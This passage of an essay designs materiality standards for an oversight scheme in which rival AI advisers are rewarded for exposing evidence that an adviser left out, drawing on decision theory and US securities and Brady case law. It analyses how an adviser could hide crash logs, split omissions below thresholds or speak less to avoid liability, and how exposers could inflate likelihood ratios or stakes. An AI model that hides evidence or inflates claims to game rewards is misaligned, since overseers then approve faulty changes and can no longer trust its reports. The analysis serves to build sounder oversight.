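If nobody can list the later decisions, it is tempting to drop them altogether and measure how far the log moved the overseer's belief. Frankel and Kamenica investigate which measures of this sort equal the value of information in at least one decision problem. They call those measures valid, and prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

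- News that leaves the belief where it was counts for zero.
- No news counts for less than zero.
- When two pieces of news arrive one after the other, the expected total doesn't depend on which comes first.

The plain distance between the old belief and the new one fails the third condition. Suppose an exposer has the result of the 80%/20% test and a full inspection that settles whether the software is faulty. If the inspection comes first, it moves the belief by 0.18 on average, and the test then adds nothing. If the test comes first, it moves the belief by 0.108 on average and the inspection adds another 0.150, for a total of 0.258. The exposer would get 43% more credit for holding back the inspection. With squared distance, the average total is 0.09 in either order. Frankel and Kamenica show that no true distance measure can be valid, and that the valid measures are also the only payment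 rules that never give a seller of evidence a reason to delay it, assuming all the evidence is eventually revealed.

Scoring a log by how much uncertainty it removes fails the second condition. The crash log takes the overseer from fairly confident that the change is safe to quite unsure, which raises entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. The exposer would therefore get a negative score for producing the most useful document in the case.

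| Measure | Log with a ratio of 1.5 | Log with a ratio of 4 | Weak log as a share of the strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for approving or rejecting | 0 | 8.46 | 0% |
| Value with an engineer on call as an option | 0.14 | 8.46 | 2% |
| Squared distance between beliefs | 0.0018 | 0.043 | 4% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.009 | 0.164 | 6% |
| Distance between beliefs | 0.043 | 0.208 | 21% |
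| Entropy removed, in bits | −0.12 | −0.42 | No sensible share |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the table is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. Both it and squared distance are valid, and Frankel and Kamenica explain how they differ. When there are only two states, any decision problem is equivalent to a collection of yes-or-no choices that switch at different probabilities. If these switching points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value of news is proportional to the squared distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to a collection with far more switching points near 0 and 1.

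Even a valid measure of belief movement depends on an assumption about which decisions matter, and whoever picks the measure makes that assumption without stating it. Spreading weight evenly across switching probabilities counts a choice that switches at a fault probability of 0.8 as much as one that switches at 1/6. Where faults do several times as much harm as safe changes do good, nearly all real decisions will switch at low probabilities. It would be better to choose the weights openly.

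### What people do with valuable evidence

These values all assume that the decision-maker uses the evidence as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that real people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the ideal value as an upper limit and compares it with what people achieve.

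Their measure starts from the decisions that someone already makes. Let $R(X)$ be the best average payoff that anyone could get from knowing $X$, let $D$ be the person's existing decisions and let $V$ be the new evidence (not the $V(q)$ above). The value that the evidence adds is

$$R(D \text{ together with } V) - R(D).$$

The idea is that any information a person uses leaves traces in their decisions. If the overseer already rejects every change with a certain bug, a log describing the bug adds nothing to that decision, even if it would be informative to a newcomer. It is sensible for a materiality standard to deny credit for exposing what the decision-maker effectively knew.

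Guo and colleagues tested the measure on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with the help of one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two house features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them, so it had more to add to human guesses. By the researchers' measure, that model could have cut the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own guesses, compared with 2.0 for the other.

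This advantage disappeared when people saw no explanation. Their errors fell by 6.0 points with the better-informed model and 6.3 with the other, with overlapping intervals. When the researchers added a standard explanation and highlighted the features through which the model added most to human judgment, errors fell by 6.9 points with the better-informed model but only 5.3 with the other. Guo and colleagues designed the task to contain extra information and describe it as a proof of concept, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other settings.

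The result counts against trying to prevent inflated relevance by banning claims about importance and presenting only the evidence. Pointing out the valuable part seems to have made the information usable. But the same kind of highlighting was associated with a smaller improvement when the model had less to add.

People can also leave most of a signal unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in that task, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgments contained about 30%. An overseer might likewise read a log worth 8.46 and approve anyway. The exposure would then have no effect, even though the exposer did what the scheme should encourage. This is a reason to base credit on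 the best use of the evidence rather than on what the overseer did with it.

### The cost of one more disclosure

Information also takes time to read. Craswell (2006) argues in *Taking Information Seriously* that courts in contract law should weigh the benefits of each additional disclosure against its drawbacks, including that it can obscure more important information. Suppose an adviser attaches a harmless log to the file, and the clutter makes the overseer overlook the crash log one time in twenty. The harmless log has no value for the decision, and including it lowers the decision's value by 0.42 on average, so the adviser would have helped the overseer by leaving it out.

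A duty to disclose can also discourage people from looking. Craswell credits this point to the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, whose example is an oil company that explores land before buying it and would have to share its findings with the owner. Craswell thinks such cases are rare in the courts, where the usual defendant withheld bad news it had received in the ordinary course of business. An adviser that chooses which tests to run is closer to the oil company. If it must disclose every crash, it may prefer not to run the test, which would leave no omission for a rival to expose.

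Craswell mainly objects to what he calls the "quantized" view of information, on which a party has either disclosed a fact accurately, withheld it or misstated it. Disclosure comes in degrees, since a crash log on line 31,000 of an attachment is technically disclosed but the overseer may never find it. Craswell also observes that one item can be both true and false, in that it gives accurate information about one matter and invites a wrong inference about another. For example, a log can be authentic but come with a claimed ratio of 4 when the correct ratio is 1.5.

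He illustrates the difficulty with a landowner who has heard from the head of the zoning board that a restriction may be coming. He asks whether she should give the buyer a transcript of the conversation or the probability of a restriction, and who should calculate that probability. The buyer would have to either interpret the transcript or trust the seller's number. The software overseer has the same choice between a raw log, which it may misread, and a ratio from an exposer who stands to gain a reward.

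### An exaggerated log

The exposer in the earlier example passes off a log with a ratio of 1.5 as one with a ratio of 4, and so persuades the overseer to reject the change. A measure of belief movement gives the exposer full credit, because the overseer's belief moved as far as it would have for a log that really had a ratio of 4. Using squared instead of plain distance changes nothing, since the overseer ends up with the same belief in both cases.

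Using the overseer's new belief in the value formula doesn't help, because the formula then gives 8.46, the same as for evidence that really supports that belief. The evidence here supported a probability of only 1/7, so the overseer gave up an approval worth 1.43, and that loss is the true expected effect of the exposure.

Guo and colleagues define a version of their measure that covers this case. In their example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has heard that the temperature is 18°C when it is 21°C. They take the average payoff from acting on the wrong reading when the right one holds, and subtract the payoff from acting without any reading. For the inflated log this is 0 − 1.43 = −1.43. Frankel and Kamenica observe that $v(p,q)$ is also the loss from believing $q$ when the data indicate $p$, which is 1.43 for $p = 1/7$ and $q = 4/13$. The same formula therefore gives both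 the gain from an honest log and the harm from an inflated one, as long as someone knows which of the two beliefs the evidence supports.

If nobody does, a graded measure can be worse than the yes-or-no test. Under the outcome-change test, an exposer only has to push the ratio past 1.8 and gains nothing by pushing it further. Under a value measure that relies on the exposer's figure, claiming a ratio of 1.9 is worth about 0.5, claiming 4 is worth 8.5, and claiming 20 is worth 31. More exaggeration earns more credit until the overseer stops believing the claim.

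Realised gains would eventually reveal the exaggeration. Of every seven changes rejected because of such logs, on average one is faulty and six are safe, so the rejections save 50 and lose 60. Individual results vary so much that it would take about 860 cases for the average loss to differ from zero by the usual two standard errors. A more practical check is whether the average gain matches the 8.46 the exposer claimed, and about 18 cases would be enough to show that it doesn't. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and that someone finds out whether each rejected change was faulty.

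### Who supplies the numbers

Calculating the value of the omitted information requires the payoffs, the probability assigned to a fault before the exposure, and the likelihood ratio. An exposer who controls any one of these can make a worthless log look valuable without changing the other two.

Take the payoffs first. If a fault costs 70 instead of 50, approval is worth $10 - 80q$ and the overseer switches at 0.125. The log with a ratio of 1.5 now changes the decision and is worth 1.43. An exposer therefore has every reason to dwell on how terrible a fault would be. The starting probability works in the same way. If the exposer persuades the overseer that it had been at 0.13 all along, the same log takes it to 0.18 and is worth about 1. (The adviser who hid the log has the opposite interest in each case, so giving it the job would only reverse the bias.)

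The overseer can set both numbers in advance by recording the stakes when it takes on the decision, and its probability of a fault before it hears about any omission. Later arguments about how serious a fault is then don't affect the credit.

People sometimes disagree in good faith about the stakes. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors penalise a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. For such cases, Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's ordering to compare sources of information at every possible switching point. When they compared five AI models that diagnose heart problems from chest X-rays, one model did best at every switching point, so disagreement about the stakes could not have changed which model was best.

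A single log rarely settles the decision whatever the stakes, but a reviewer can still work out the range of stakes over which it matters. Starting from a fault probability of 0.10, a log with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 affects the decision only if a fault costs between 60 and 90. A log with a ratio of 4 affects it if a fault costs between 22.5 and 90. Above 90, the overseer would have rejected the change without either log. An overseer who is sure that a fault costs between 45 and 55 can dismiss the first log and act on the second without settling on an exact figure.

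The likelihood ratio is harder to set beforehand, because only the adviser who hid the log knew it existed. The natural source is a record of how often faulty and safe changes have crashed, kept by someone with no stake in the reward. Such a record can also supply a missing starting probability. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know how common each state is, but knows how likely each result is in each state and sees the overall distribution of results. If a test crashes on 80% of faulty changes and 20% of safe ones, and 26% of all tests crash, then 10% of changes must be faulty. When several explanations fit the results, the paper's decision-maker judges each action by how it does under the worst of them. But the method takes the 80% and the 20% as known, so if the exposer supplies them, the starting probability also depends on the exposer.

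## What a reasonable investor would want to know

Under American securities law, a company that misleads investors by leaving out a fact is liable only if the fact was material. Courts judge materiality by considering how a reasonable investor would have regarded the fact, which they do without most of these numbers.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which concerned a proxy statement, the document a company sends its shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would have thought it important to the vote. The appeals court had counted any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" think important. According to LexPlug's case summary, *TSC Indus., Inc. v. Northway, Inc*, the justices thought this was too low a standard because managers afraid of being sued would disclose everything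 and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Likewise, a sensible software overseer might care about hundreds of the forty thousand lines in a test run's output, but would probably care about only a few.

The Court also worded the test as requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A log of a memory error might alter the mix a lot if the adviser has just told the overseer that the team fixed all the memory errors. If the overseer already has five logs of the same error, a sixth alters the mix very little.

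### The chance of a merger

*TSC* concerned events that had already happened, but advisers often omit evidence about events that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), which extended the *TSC* standard to securities fraud. From 1976, Basic's officers were discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering, but the company publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

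Basic relied on a rule from another appeals court, under which merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal. Supporters of the rule argued that early talks often collapse, so news of them would mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting a lower court, that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". Supporters also said that secrecy helps companies negotiate. The Court thought this might bear on whether a company has a duty to speak, but not on whether the talks matter to an investor. It accepted that managers would find a bright line easier to follow, but held that any rule that makes a single fact decisive will cover too much or too little.

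The Court adopted a balancing test from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 appeals court decision about a mining company that had found a rich ore deposit. Under this test, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable it is and how large its effect would be, compared with the company's activity as a whole.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $20 if it stays independent and $46 if a merger goes through. A 5% chance of the merger adds

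$$0.05 \times (46 - 20) = 1.30$$

dollars to the value of a share. That is more than six times as much as a certain sale of a warehouse that adds $0.20. A 30% chance adds $7.80. Under the rule that Basic wanted, the company could have denied the talks at that stage, and a shareholder who believed the denial and sold at $20 would have given up $7.80 a share on average without any legal claim. (The Court spoke of balancing probability and magnitude, not multiplying them, so a judge could give a small chance of ruin more weight than this sum does.)

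The same reasoning applies to the software overseer. Suppose the adviser arguing for approval left out a report that the change has a 1 in 200 chance of corrupting the customer database, which would mean a loss of 400, in addition to the faults already considered. The expected loss of 2 lowers the value of approval from 4 to 2. The overseer would still approve, so the report is immaterial under the outcome-change test. But a reasonable overseer would surely want to know about a risk that halves the value of approval.

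But this lets an exposer inflate both the probability and the size of the loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 40,000 has an expected loss of 4, enough to wipe out the whole value of approval, and nobody has enough experience of such rare events to contradict the exposer. *Basic* partly addresses this by judging probability from what people did at the time, such as passing board resolutions or negotiating. In *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, insiders who knew about the ore had bought shares, and the court treated their purchases as evidence that the discovery was important. For software, similar evidence would be whether the developers started an urgent repair after seeing the crash. Like an overseer's past approvals, that choice would predate any reward.

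### Important facts and false denials

The appeals court in *Basic* had held that denying merger talks makes them material, even if they would otherwise be too minor to matter, because their existence makes the denial untrue. The Supreme Court rejected this because the law requires a statement to be misleading about a *material* fact. Similarly, an adviser who says there were no crashes when there was one harmless crash has made a false statement, and a scheme may well penalise the adviser for that. But the crash is still harmless, so whoever exposes it shouldn't get a reward for important evidence.

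A deliberate omission can suggest that the omitted fact was important. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, takes this view of companies that misstate their accounts on purpose. Management's intent doesn't make an error material, but managers who distort a figure to improve reported earnings presumably expect investors to care about it. Similarly, an adviser that hides a log presumably expects it to matter. But an adviser that expects its rival to make a fuss about any crash also has a reason to hide harmless logs, which weakens this evidence.

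### Two cut-offs

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the best-known attempt to introduce a fixed numerical cut-off, which would have made the standard easier to apply. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, and the investors who sued said it made up about 70% of the company's sales. From 1999, doctors and researchers told Matrixx about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. By September 2003, one doctor had seen ten such patients and was about to present his findings. Matrixx wrote to him that he didn't have permission to use its name or its products' names, and he removed Zicam from his poster. The company then forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, and later by 80%, without mentioning the reports.

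Matrixx argued that such reports are immaterial unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a pattern so strong. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and drug regulators draw conclusions about causes from other kinds of evidence, so reasonable investors would too. But the mere existence of reports is not enough, and courts have to consider their "source, content, and context". This matters because, as Matrixx pointed out, colds can also damage the sense of smell. But one of the patients reported to Matrixx had not had a cold, another had felt severe burning in his nose immediately before losing his sense of smell, and earlier studies had linked zinc, Zicam's active ingredient, to the same problem.

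A significance cut-off would exclude much of the evidence that matters to the software overseer. The earlier record, for example, showed four crashes among 20 faulty changes and one among 20 safe ones. If such crashes were equally common in both groups, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the evidence is far from statistically significant. Yet its likelihood ratio of 4, taken at face value, is enough to change the overseer's decision from approval to rejection. An overseer who waited for significance would approve many changes that it should reject. But such a small sample also makes it easy for the exposer to exaggerate, so the Court's requirement to consider the source and context of the evidence matters here.

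The other cut-off came from accounting. Companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is immaterial unless it involves something particularly bad, such as executives stealing. The SEC bulletin describes a company that overstated its net income by 4%, and rejects the conclusion that the error must be immaterial. An accountant can start with a percentage but then has to consider the circumstances. A small error may still hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turn a loss into a profit, keep a company within the terms of its loans or trigger a manager's bonus.

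In each of these examples, someone's decision changes at a particular number. A $2 million error is tiny for a company with $1 billion in sales, but it can turn a $1 million loss into a $1 million profit, and some lenders and investors will react to that. This supports having the software overseer check an omission against every decision on the list it drew up in advance, because the size of a change in probability is a poor guide to whether it crosses a threshold.

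The SEC was also responding to deliberate abuse. In a speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some companies intentionally recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then argued that they were too small to matter. An adviser trained on thousands of cases would probably learn to do the same. If the scheme ignored any omission that changed the value of approval by less than 5%, the adviser could leave out ten pieces of evidence that each changed it by 4%. The bulletin tells accountants to consider errors both separately and together, which would catch this if someone found enough of the omitted evidence.

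### Half-truths and silence

An omission can be very important and still be legal. The company in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) owned terminals that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, its shares fell by about 41%.

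In the Macquarie case, an investor sued under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, which prohibits false statements and the omission of material facts needed to make a company's statements "not misleading". The Supreme Court held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. It likened a half-truth to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and a pure omission to the child not mentioning the cake. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Court had described a half-truth as saying one thing and holding back another. The Court sent Macquarie back without deciding whether the company had told any half-truths.

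An adviser tells a half-truth if it tells the overseer "we ran 400 tests and fixed the problems we found" but leaves out a crash that nobody fixed. If it never mentions testing, leaving out the crash is a pure omission. Under the anti-fraud rule, the adviser could be liable only for the half-truth, although the overseer needed the crash log equally in both cases. This gives advisers a reason to say less. Justice Sotomayor acknowledged this in *Matrixx*, writing that companies can control what they have to disclose by controlling what they say to the market (HBW Insight, 2011).

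The Court contrasted the anti-fraud rule with Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement that a company files before selling securities. Section 11 also makes companies liable for leaving out material facts that they were required to state, even if they said nothing on the subject. A scheme for AI advisers could likewise list in advance what they must hand over, such as every failed test, and apply the materiality standard only when deciding rewards. It wouldn't need to limit rewards to exposing half-truths, because an exposer can help the overseer without proving that the rival misled anyone.

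### What everyone already knew

The total mix includes facts that investors already have, so a company can answer a lawsuit by showing that the market knew the omitted fact. Lawyers call this the *truth-on-the-market* defence. Courts generally require that the truth reached investors with enough force to offset the misleading impression, so a sentence in an obscure trade journal may not be enough.

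In the Macquarie dispute, the limit on sulphur was a public regulation, so revealing it would have told the market nothing new. The investor said Macquarie had concealed that No. 6 fuel oil was its terminals' largest single product, and revealing how heavily the terminals depended on the oil might have told the market a great deal. An exposer could present both facts together and claim credit for revealing the whole danger, but under the total-mix test it should get credit only for what the second fact adds to the first.

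The total mix of information is easier to establish for an AI overseer than for a market, because the scheme can record every document the overseer receives. But an exposer who points out a crash buried deep in an attachment has arguably changed the mix, because nothing had drawn the overseer's attention to it.

### Measuring importance by the share price

When an omitted fact about a company becomes public, the change in share price seems to measure the fact's materiality directly, because it shows how people with their own money at stake react. After a news agency reported that regulators were looking into Zicam, Matrixx shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, or about 12%. The company then issued a press release calling the claims unfounded, and the next day the shares were back at $13.40. Three days after that, a national television programme reported the doctor's findings and the shares fell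 to $9.94.

The recovery is a reason for caution about using price to measure materiality, because the market reacted to the company's denial as well as to the evidence. A price reflects what investors believe, which a confident falsehood can change. For a software overseer, the nearest equivalent to a price change is a change in its estimate of the probability of a fault, and an exposer who exaggerates is trying to change that estimate.

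Other news can also affect the price. Macquarie's 41% fall followed an announcement of lost business, so it reflects both the bad results and whatever investors learned about the company's dependence on the oil. A small movement may be normal variation. If a share typically moves by 1.5% a day, a fall of 1.9% over two days is well within its usual range.

The SEC bulletin allows accountants to use past volatility as a guide and tells them to consider an expected market reaction, but calls potential market reaction by itself "too blunt an instrument to be depended on". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is stricter. The commentary on its model jury instruction, *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, cites a 2017 ruling that price movements are relevant to whether investors relied on a statement, not to whether it was material. An earlier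 ruling had refused to make materiality depend on an immediate change in the price.

### Two rulings from 2025

*In re Walmart* (2025), a decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, shows how much can depend on exact wording. Federal prosecutors began investigating Walmart's opioid sales in 2016. In its filings, Walmart said it had disclosed any liability that was "reasonably possible and may be material", but it didn't mention the investigation until June 2018. Its shares fell about 5% when journalists revealed in 2020 that prosecutors had nearly brought criminal charges.

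The court ruled for Walmart. It reasoned that an investigation is not yet a liability, and that the investors had not plausibly shown that this one was a reasonably possible and potentially material liability when Walmart made its earlier statements. It found Walmart's later disclosures sufficient. The ruling protects a company from being judged by what people learned afterwards, which is also why the Ninth Circuit tells jurors to consider the circumstances at the time of the omission. But it also rewards careful drafting, since an adviser could promise to report every "confirmed fault" and leave out all the crashes still under investigation.

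In *Sneed v. Talphera*, also from 2025, the Ninth Circuit considered a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. According to the court's commentary on the jury instructions, a company that leaves out specific instructions the regulator requires for health workers doesn't necessarily mislead investors. Similarly, an engineer who maintains the software may need a log that would make no difference to an overseer deciding whether to approve the software.

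The commentary also cites a 2022 ruling that people who sue over highly technical information must explain why investors would see a meaningful difference between one set of data and another. A similar requirement would be useful for exposers, who would have to explain how a log changes the probability of a fault or the harm it would cause, rather than just call the log alarming.

### A reasonable overseer

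Replacing the reasonable investor with a reasonable overseer gives a standard based on importance. Omitted evidence can meet either this standard or the outcome-change test without meeting the other. The verdicts in the last column of the table below are judgments, since the securities cases don't set a numerical threshold.

| Fault probability before the log | Likelihood ratio of the log | Value of approval without and with the log | Outcome-change test | Important to a reasonable overseer? |
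|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 4 → −8.5 | Material | Yes |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 4 → 1.4 | Immaterial | Probably |
| 0.01 | 15 | 9.4 → 2.1 | Immaterial | Yes |
| 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.4 → −0.4 | Material | Probably not |

The third row is the strongest argument for the securities standard. Under it, an adviser with an otherwise excellent case can no longer hide strong evidence just because the overseer would have approved anyway. In the last row, the standard doesn't give a large reward for a very weak log just because the decision was nearly even when the log arrived.

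A reasonable overseer is also a fixed standard that the exposer can't change by persuasion, as long as the exposer hasn't misled whoever decides what such an overseer would think.

Even then, the standard shares the weakness of Lord Mustill's test for insurers. The log in the second row probably qualifies as important at its correct ratio, so an exposer who inflated the ratio could collect the same fixed reward as one who reported it honestly. The securities standard can establish that a rival should have disclosed the log, but someone must separately check whether the exposer described its importance accurately.

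### Is the test circular?

The standard is nearly circular because it defines important facts as those that a reasonable investor would consider important. But the investor has a particular decision to make, such as how to vote or whether to sell, which excludes facts with no bearing on that decision. The standard doesn't specify how much bearing is enough, and judges can disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

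Judges have often disagreed about what a reasonable investor would want to know. In both *Basic* and *Matrixx*, the trial court dismissed the omissions as immaterial and the appeals court reversed. In the subtitle of a law journal note on *Matrixx*, Brecher complains that the decision throws companies "off the scent" of a definition of materiality. Accountants have had similar trouble. According to the SEC bulletin, the board that sets American accounting standards had looked at contradictory studies. One found that auditors' judgments of materiality lacked uniformity, and another suggested that many auditors used a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income.

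The board nevertheless decided that no general formula could capture everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment". Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts still defended the bulletin's approach 25 years later, though some thought people needed better training in applying it. One defender, Lynn Turner, was the bulletin's architect, so he was unlikely to say it had failed. The defenders' best argument, which Levitt's experience with the 5% rule supports, is that a dishonest party knows exactly how much it can hide if the threshold is precise.

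That argument is strong for advisers who omit evidence, but less so for exposers. A vague standard produces inconsistent decisions, which an exposer can exploit by making many weak claims. If a judge mistakenly accepts one trivial omission in ten as material, a hundred trivial claims earn ten rewards. Investors rarely try this because lawsuits are slow and expensive, but an AI exposer can produce a hundred claims in minutes. Case-by-case judgment may therefore work less well for AI advisers than it has in the courts, unless exposers are penalized for weak claims.

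Inconsistency is much easier to measure among AI judges. A court cannot try the same case fifty times, but a scheme can give fifty separate judges the same file and count how many rate the omitted log as important. If forty-eight agree, the vagueness of "important" has done little harm in that case. If they split evenly, a reward based on one judge's opinion is close to a coin toss. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, though, because the same exaggeration could mislead all fifty if they are copies of one model.

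## What undermines confidence in a verdict

When American prosecutors withhold evidence from the defence, judges also have to decide how much it mattered, but they start from an actual verdict. The evidence is material if it casts enough doubt on that verdict.

The duty to disclose comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they suppress evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment, whether they act in good faith or bad. Brady's lawyers had asked for his accomplice's statements, and the one prosecutors withheld could have affected only his sentence, so he got a new trial on punishment alone. A log could likewise be material to how closely the software overseer should watch a change but not to whether the overseer should approve it.

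The Supreme Court did not define "material" in *Brady*. The current test comes from its 1985 decision in *United States v. Bagley*. Evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different had the prosecution disclosed it. A reasonable probability is one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome".

The government had offered inducements to two witnesses against Bagley, but the prosecutor did not disclose them when asked about any such deals. The judge, who had tried the case without a jury, later said that knowing about the inducements would not have changed his verdict. A federal appeals court disagreed with him and held that withholding this sort of evidence always requires a reversal, but the Supreme Court rejected that automatic rule.

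*Bagley* also recognises a less direct harm. A defence lawyer who makes a specific request and gets an incomplete answer will assume that nothing else exists, and may drop an investigation or a whole line of defence. Judges can take that into account. Similarly, if the adviser for rejection asks for every crash log and receives three out of four, the harm includes whatever the adviser would have found by following up the missing log. But an exposer can always claim that this follow-up would have revealed something devastating, so a scheme that counts this harm should identify the inquiry the adviser dropped and then run it.

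### What the defendant doesn't have to show

The Supreme Court explained the test most fully in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). Curtis Kyles's first murder trial in Louisiana ended with a deadlocked jury. At the second, four eyewitnesses identified him and the jury convicted him. He was facing execution when it emerged that the state had withheld evidence. According to the Court, this included early eyewitness statements, a list of licence numbers of parked cars, and statements by an informant known as Beanie. The defence had argued that Beanie framed Kyles, partly to collect reward money, and Beanie did collect $1,600. The Court decided that Kyles should have a new trial.

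Under the Court's standard, a defendant has to show that, without the omitted evidence, he didn't get a trial whose verdict deserves confidence. He does not have to show that an acquittal was more likely than not. The Court has never expressed this threshold as a number.

An omission can undermine confidence in a verdict even if the remaining evidence would have been enough to convict. Suppose five competent overseers read the complete file on a software change, including the omitted log, and three approve the change while two reject it. Approval is defensible on the full evidence, so the omission would not be material under a sufficiency test. But there is roughly a 40% chance that the log would have led to a rejection, which is a good reason to doubt the original approval.

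Judges must also weigh all the suppressed evidence together, much as the SEC tells accountants to do with errors. Judges examine what each item proves, then consider the combined effect, so a prosecutor can't defend several omissions by arguing that each was immaterial on its own.

The state pointed out that the police had never given some of the evidence to the prosecutor. The Supreme Court answered that prosecutors have a duty to learn what others working for the government know, and can set up procedures to do so. Otherwise the police would decide what the defence gets to see. Similarly, an adviser made up of several AI agents should be responsible for omitting a crash that its testing agent saw but didn't pass on.

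### A laptop and a homemade silencer

*Klein v. Martin*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2026, concerns evidence that might have destroyed a witness's credibility without changing the verdict. Someone shot Jodi Torok in the head at her apartment in Maryland. She survived but lost the baby she was carrying. Police found a .380-calibre bullet and casing on the floor near her, along with a Gatorade bottle that had tape around its mouth and a hole in the bottom. Prosecutors said the bottle was a homemade silencer. A jury convicted Charles Brandon Martin, whom Torok had been dating, as an accessory to attempted murder.

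Sheri Carter, another of Martin's girlfriends, testified that she had seen him looking up silencers on a laptop he kept at her home. She said he had told her it came from a former employer, and that he got rid of it after the shooting. The prosecution had not disclosed a forensic report on five computers that police found at Martin's own home, one of which was a laptop from a former employer. According to the report, there was no evidence that anyone had used that laptop since 2005, three years before the searches Carter described, and a search for words such as "silencer" turned up nothing. If this was the laptop Carter meant, Martin had neither used it to research silencers nor disposed of it.

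The rest of the evidence against Martin included the following:

- A hair on the bottle's tape could not have come from 99.94% of North Americans, but it could have come from Martin.
- Traces of DNA on the mouth of the bottle ruled out 96% of the black population but not Martin, who is black. (They didn't rule out Torok either.)
- Michael Bradley, the brother of another girlfriend, testified that shortly before the shooting Martin was upstairs with Bradley's brother, who had fetched medical tape and a Gatorade bottle. Police found matching tape in the house.
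- Martin owned a .380-calibre pistol, which police never found. Bradley said that Martin came back to the house later that day with a paper bag and told Bradley's brother to get rid of it.
- Torok had refused to have an abortion and planned to go to court for child support. On the day of the shooting, Martin texted to ask what time she was working.

A Maryland appeals court assumed that the report would have led the jury to disbelieve Carter completely. It still found no reasonable probability of a different result, because the other evidence linking Martin to the crime was so strong. This follows *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that evidence can be immaterial even if it entirely discredits a prosecution witness, as long as the other evidence strongly supports the conviction.

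A lower Maryland court had ordered a new trial, and a federal district court and a divided federal appeals court later sided with Martin too. The Supreme Court reversed under a 1996 statute that requires federal judges to defer to state courts. Martin could win only if every fair-minded judge would reject the higher Maryland court's conclusion that the report was immaterial, and the justices held that a fair-minded judge could accept it. They did not have to decide whether they would have found the report immaterial themselves, so *Klein* is weak evidence of where the line for materiality lies.

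Omitted evidence can undermine confidence in a verdict when there is little other evidence, as in *Smith v. Cain* (2012). Only one witness linked Juan Smith to a set of murders, and prosecutors hadn't disclosed his earlier statement that he couldn't identify any of the killers. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. A dissenting justice applied the same rules to the same record and would have upheld the conviction. An essay in Inquest criticizes the test as so subjective that judges could justify almost any ruling.

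### Assuming the worst about the evidence

The Maryland court didn't have to work out how badly the report would have damaged Carter, because it assumed the greatest possible damage and checked whether the verdict would have been the same. An overseer can test an exposer's claim in the same way, by assuming that everything the exposer says about the log is true and checking whether the decision would have changed. Someone needs to find the log's correct likelihood ratio only if it would have.

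The method works especially well for evidence that only discredits other evidence, because such evidence can at most return the probability to what it was before the discredited evidence was considered. Suppose the overseer put the probability of a fault at 0.25 before any testing. The adviser then reported clean test results, which are three times as common for safe changes as for faulty ones, and the probability fell to 0.10. Later a rival exposes a note showing that the test program always reports success. The clean results are now worthless, so the probability returns to 0.25 and the overseer should reject the change. If the exposer claims that the note raises the probability to 0.60, the overseer can see from its own earlier estimate that this is too high.

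The limit holds only if the note affects nothing else. If the same program produced the evidence on which the 0.25 was based, that figure is unreliable too. And if the adviser rigged the program, it may have known about a fault. An exposer who wants to inflate the importance of discrediting evidence will therefore say that it changes how the overseer should see everything else. The federal appeals court in *Klein* accepted a similar argument, that the report would have supported the defence's theory that the bottle was a device for smoking marijuana. The Supreme Court replied that a fair-minded judge could find this far-fetched, since the bottle didn't smell of marijuana and nobody had explained the hole in the bottom. A scheme could require an exposer to list each piece of evidence that an omission weakens and explain how.

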